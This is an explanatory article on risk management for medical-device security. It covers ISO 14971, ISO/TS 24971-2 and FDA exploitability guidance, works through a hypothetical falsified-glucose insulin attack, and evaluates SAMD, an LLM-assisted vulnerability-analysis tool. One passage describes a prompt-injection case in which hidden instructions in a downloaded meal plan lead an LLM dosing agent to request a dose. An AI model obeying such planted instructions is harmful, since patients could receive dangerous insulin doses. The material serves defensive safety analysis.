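Harm means injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and a hazardous situation is a circumstance that exposes people, property or the environment to a hazard. In an example from ISO (2020), the insulation on a wire inside a device cracks, the wire becomes live and a user opens the cover. The hazard is electricity, the hazardous situation is the user's exposure to 220 volts, and the harm would be an electric shock. The shuttle team's hazards, such as a shuttle moving towards a person without braking, are closer to hazardous situations in this standard.

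### Which security risks belong in the safety file

A security weakness can start a sequence of events that ends in injury. ISO mentions altered laboratory results and devices that stop working. It also mentions the disclosure of health information, which does not injure anyone by itself. A maker might sort its risks like this:

| Event | Security file | Safety file |
|---|---|---|
| Someone alters a patient's readings | Yes | Yes |
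| Ransomware stops a dosing service | Yes | Yes, because patients miss doses |
| Someone copies patients' records | Yes | Only if the copy could help someone injure a patient |
| News of a break-in damages the maker's reputation | Yes | No |
| A sensor wears out | No | Yes |

It can be hard to tell whether a loss of data counts as harm. The introduction to ISO's newest guidance, reproduced in Certifico's *ISO/TS 24971-2:2026* (2026), counts data as property. Deleting a patient's records might therefore be harm, but copying them might not be, because the records stay intact.

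A data leak can also lead to injury. *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who extracts a patient's private details from an insulin-dosing model and uses them to choose harmful false readings. The maker should link the two records, as the shuttle team did for theft of its network.

### Two linked processes

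The Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI), an American standards body, publishes the main documents on connecting the two files. Its technical report TIR57 applies the principles of ISO 14971 to security threats. According to the trade magazine 24x7, AAMI started from ISO 14971 because manufacturers already knew the standard and had processes for it. TIR57 concentrates on design, and a companion report, TIR97, covers devices already in production or use. In the standard SW96, AAMI (2023) turns this guidance into requirements for the device's whole life.

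The security team has to tell the safety team about any threat that could injure a patient, and the safety team has to tell the security team about any safety control that an attacker could misuse. For example, if the safety team adds a remote shut-off to an infusion pump, the security team has to ask who else could use it. The FDA also wants device makers to explain in their applications how they transfer security risks into the safety assessment.

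In April 2025, Mitra and colleagues found that the published summaries of over 65% of machine-learning medical devices described either no security assessment method or an inadequate one. Some makers may have done more than they published.

### Why the FDA uses exploitability

ISO 14971 defines risk in the usual way for safety, which requires a probability. The FDA considers it impossible to calculate the likelihood of a cybersecurity incident from past data or modelling, so it asks security teams to assess exploitability, meaning how easily someone could use a vulnerability. The FDA's current guidance, dated 3 February 2026, replaced a version from June 2025.

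ISO's guidance allows manufacturers to rate a risk by severity alone when they cannot estimate its probability. This is cautious, but it gives every potentially fatal attack the same priority, whether the attacker needs a published script or months in a laboratory. An exploitability rating separates easy attacks from difficult ones but, like the feasibility ratings used for cars, does not estimate how many people will attempt them.

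Before a device goes on sale, its maker can either assume the worst case for exploitability or justify a lower rating for the device's whole life. The FDA warns that exploitability is likely to rise over that life. If a hired tester can exploit a weakness today, attackers will probably be able to exploit it more easily later. The FDA also advises makers to treat hospital networks as hostile and to assume that an attacker can alter, drop and replay messages.

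### A false glucose reading

Mitra and colleagues described a hypothetical attack on d-Nav, an FDA-cleared app that recommends insulin doses. The attacker uses a weakness in the patient's Wi-Fi router to falsify glucose readings, so the patient receives too much insulin.

The following risk file is for an invented system of the same general kind. A glucose meter sends readings over home Wi-Fi to a cloud service. A model there sets insulin doses, and a pump delivers them automatically in addition to a steady background supply.

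Suppose one unit of insulin lowers this patient's blood glucose by 2 millimoles per litre (mmol/L), and the target is 6. The true reading is 7, so the right dose is

(7 − 6) / 2 = 0.5 units.

If an attacker changes the reading to 11, the dose becomes

(11 − 6) / 2 = 2.5 units,

which takes the patient from 7 down to 2. At that level, people can have seizures or lose consciousness. A real model would use more information, but a false reading could still mislead it.

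| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Insulin |
| Sequence of events | An attacker enters the home network through an unpatched router and raises the readings on their way to the cloud. The model sets too large a dose |
| Hazardous situation | The pump gives 2.5 units to a patient who needs 0.5 |
| Harm | Severe low blood glucose, which can be fatal |
| Severity | Catastrophic |
| Exploitability | High, because the router's weakness is public and the service does not check that readings are genuine |

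The maker cannot patch the patient's router. It could tell patients to do so, but many would not know how, and the FDA advises makers who pass a risk to users to consider whether those users can manage it.

The maker should therefore design for a hostile home network too. A message authentication code lets the service detect altered readings, and a counter in each message prevents an attacker from replaying yesterday's high reading. An attacker could still block the readings, so the system needs a rule for what to do when they stop. Each control brings a new risk:

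| Control | New risk | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Reject readings without a valid code and counter | A meter with a damaged key leaves the patient without extra doses | Continue the background insulin and sound an alarm |
| Give no more than 1 extra unit until a finger-prick test confirms the reading | A patient whose glucose really is 16 needs 5 units but gets 1 | Sound an alarm, and let a doctor set a different limit |
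| Sound an alarm when readings stop | Patients get used to alarms and ignore them | Wait until the gap is long enough to matter |

With the 1-unit limit, the attack lowers the patient's glucose from 7 to 5, which is harmless. The limit has to be in the pump's ordinary code, and the patient has to enter the finger-prick result on the pump itself, because an attacker could falsify a result sent over the network. A doctor should help choose the limit, since a lower one protects better against an attack but leaves more patients with high glucose for longer.

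Authentication reduces exploitability, while the dose limit makes the result less severe even if the attacker has stolen the meter's key. Because exploitability tends to rise, the maker should rely more on the limit. The maker then has to protect the pump as well. Mitra and colleagues found that a possible weakness involving remote controllers led to a recall affecting more than 90,000 insulin pump users. Another recall covered more than 64,000 pumps whose settings a stranger nearby might have been able to change. If doctors can alter the dose limit remotely, the security team has to analyse that route too.

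### What ISO/TS 24971-2 adds

In June 2026, ISO (2026) published ISO/TS 24971-2, which explains how to apply ISO 14971 to devices that use machine learning. The document covers information security, among other topics, but adds no new process or requirements.

The final draft, which CEN (2026) put to a vote in February, advises makers to include someone in the risk team who can identify security controls for connected devices. Its examples of controls include restricting who can change data, accepting only realistic values in data entry fields, and limiting the effects of a lost connection. It also asks makers to consider failures that the user would not notice. This advice is useful, but a check for realistic values would not stop the insulin attack, because 11 is an ordinary reading for someone with diabetes.

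Under the draft, manufacturers should also plan for retraining and for returning to an earlier version. A US manufacturer could cover both in a predetermined change control plan.

The testing and certification organisation NSF considers the table of example hazards the most useful part of the specification. The table's 15 rows cover subjects such as data quality, bias and data storage. But according to NSF's *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026), the document rarely gives makers a way to measure a risk or decide how much of it matters. For attacks on the model itself, makers may get more help from the FDA's 2025 draft guidance on AI devices. Mitra and colleagues report that it lists data poisoning, which ordinary benchmarks can miss, as well as model theft, model evasion and data leakage.

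### Devices that use language models

ISO/TS 24971-2 does not apply to devices that use large language models or generative AI. A scope summary for the August 2025 draft (ISO, 2025) did not mention this exclusion, so the committee may have added it late.

NSF objects that language models meet the specification's own definition of machine learning. It is also unclear how to treat a device that uses a language model only to choose from a fixed list of diagnoses. The maker has to decide whether the guidance applies and justify that decision in its risk file.

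A manufacturer whose device is excluded still has ISO 14971, which covers medical software in general, as well as SW96 and the FDA's cybersecurity guidance. For attacks on the model itself, it can use the OWASP list and the draft standard prEN 18282. It can also voluntarily apply parts of ISO/TS 24971-2, although NSF points out that the specification assumes a limited range of outputs and a correct answer to test against. A chatbot could give the same dangerous insulin advice in thousands of wordings.

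The maker can simplify the analysis by focusing on what the model can do. Suppose a language model replaces the dosing model in the invented system and can only request a dose from the pump. The hazardous situation, the harm and the dose limit stay the same, but the sequence of events might now begin with hidden instructions in a meal plan the patient downloaded. This approach does not work for a chatbot that advises patients who inject insulin by hand, because there is no pump to enforce the dose limit.

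### When the weak point is another company's device

In many industries, one manufacturer designs both a device and its cloud software, but medical AI models often depend on meters, cameras and image viewers from other companies, which patients or hospitals connect after buying them. In *SAMD*, Hallajiyan, Ge and colleagues (2026) argue that such a system can be vulnerable even if the model's own software is secure, and that the model's maker may still be liable for any resulting harm.

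Their tool, SAMD, automates part of an STPA-Sec analysis in three steps:

1. It searches the device's documents for the technologies that the device and its connected equipment use, such as Wi-Fi or an operating system.
2. It looks up the ten most recent entries for each technology in a public vulnerability database. A language model then selects those that could let an attacker insert or alter data.
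3. The language model writes an attack scenario for each selected vulnerability, ending with the effect on the patient.

One scenario involves IDx-DR, which examines retinal images for eye disease caused by diabetes. An attacker takes over another company's image viewer and changes the exposure of the images, so that IDx-DR misjudges how serious the disease is.

The researchers tried SAMD on five FDA-cleared devices:

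| Device | Purpose | Vulnerabilities selected | Confirmed by researchers | Scenarios judged correct |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| d-Nav | Insulin doses | 9 | 4 | 100% |
| ABMD | Bone density | 8 | 6 | 100% |
| IDx-DR | Diabetic eye disease | 22 | 17 | 76.5% |
| KIDScore D3 | Embryo assessment | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Oxehealth Vital Signs | Pulse and breathing | 17 | 8 | 100% |

The researchers confirmed 36 of the 57 selected vulnerabilities, a precision of 63.2%. That is good enough for a first search, since checking an entry by hand took them about two minutes and rejecting the other 21 would take about 42 minutes.

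Missed vulnerabilities are a bigger concern. The researchers checked 22 of the 108 entries that SAMD had discarded and found none that it should have kept. With a sample that small, as many as 12 of the 108 could still be relevant. The limit of ten recent entries could also exclude older weaknesses. All but one of the confirmed vulnerabilities were from 2025, whereas the router weakness in the d-Nav attack dates from 2023.

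The reported 95.3% accuracy of the attack scenarios is the average of the five devices' scores, so KIDScore D3's single scenario counts as much as IDx-DR's 17. If every scenario counts equally, about 32 of the 36 passed, or 89%. Two other language models judged the scenarios, and a scenario passed only if both accepted every step. They assessed whether each step fitted the device and the vulnerability, not whether the attack would work on real equipment. One judge came from the same company as the model that wrote the scenarios. The researchers themselves checked only five of that model's scenarios, one per device, and judged 96.2% of the steps correct. Hallajiyan and colleagues recommend a final human review.

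The study does not show how often the weak point is in connected equipment, because its totals do not separate that equipment from the device's own software. An earlier manual review by Mitra and colleagues supports the general concern, reporting that 11 of 15 machine-learning devices were susceptible to false data, with possible effects ranging from loss of vision to death.

A maker can use a tool like SAMD to decide which meters or cameras to support, and run it again as new vulnerabilities appear. Supporting fewer brands would reduce the work, but many people with diabetes want to combine a meter from one company with a pump from another. The maker of the insulin system should therefore keep the dose limit for every meter, including those with no known vulnerabilities.
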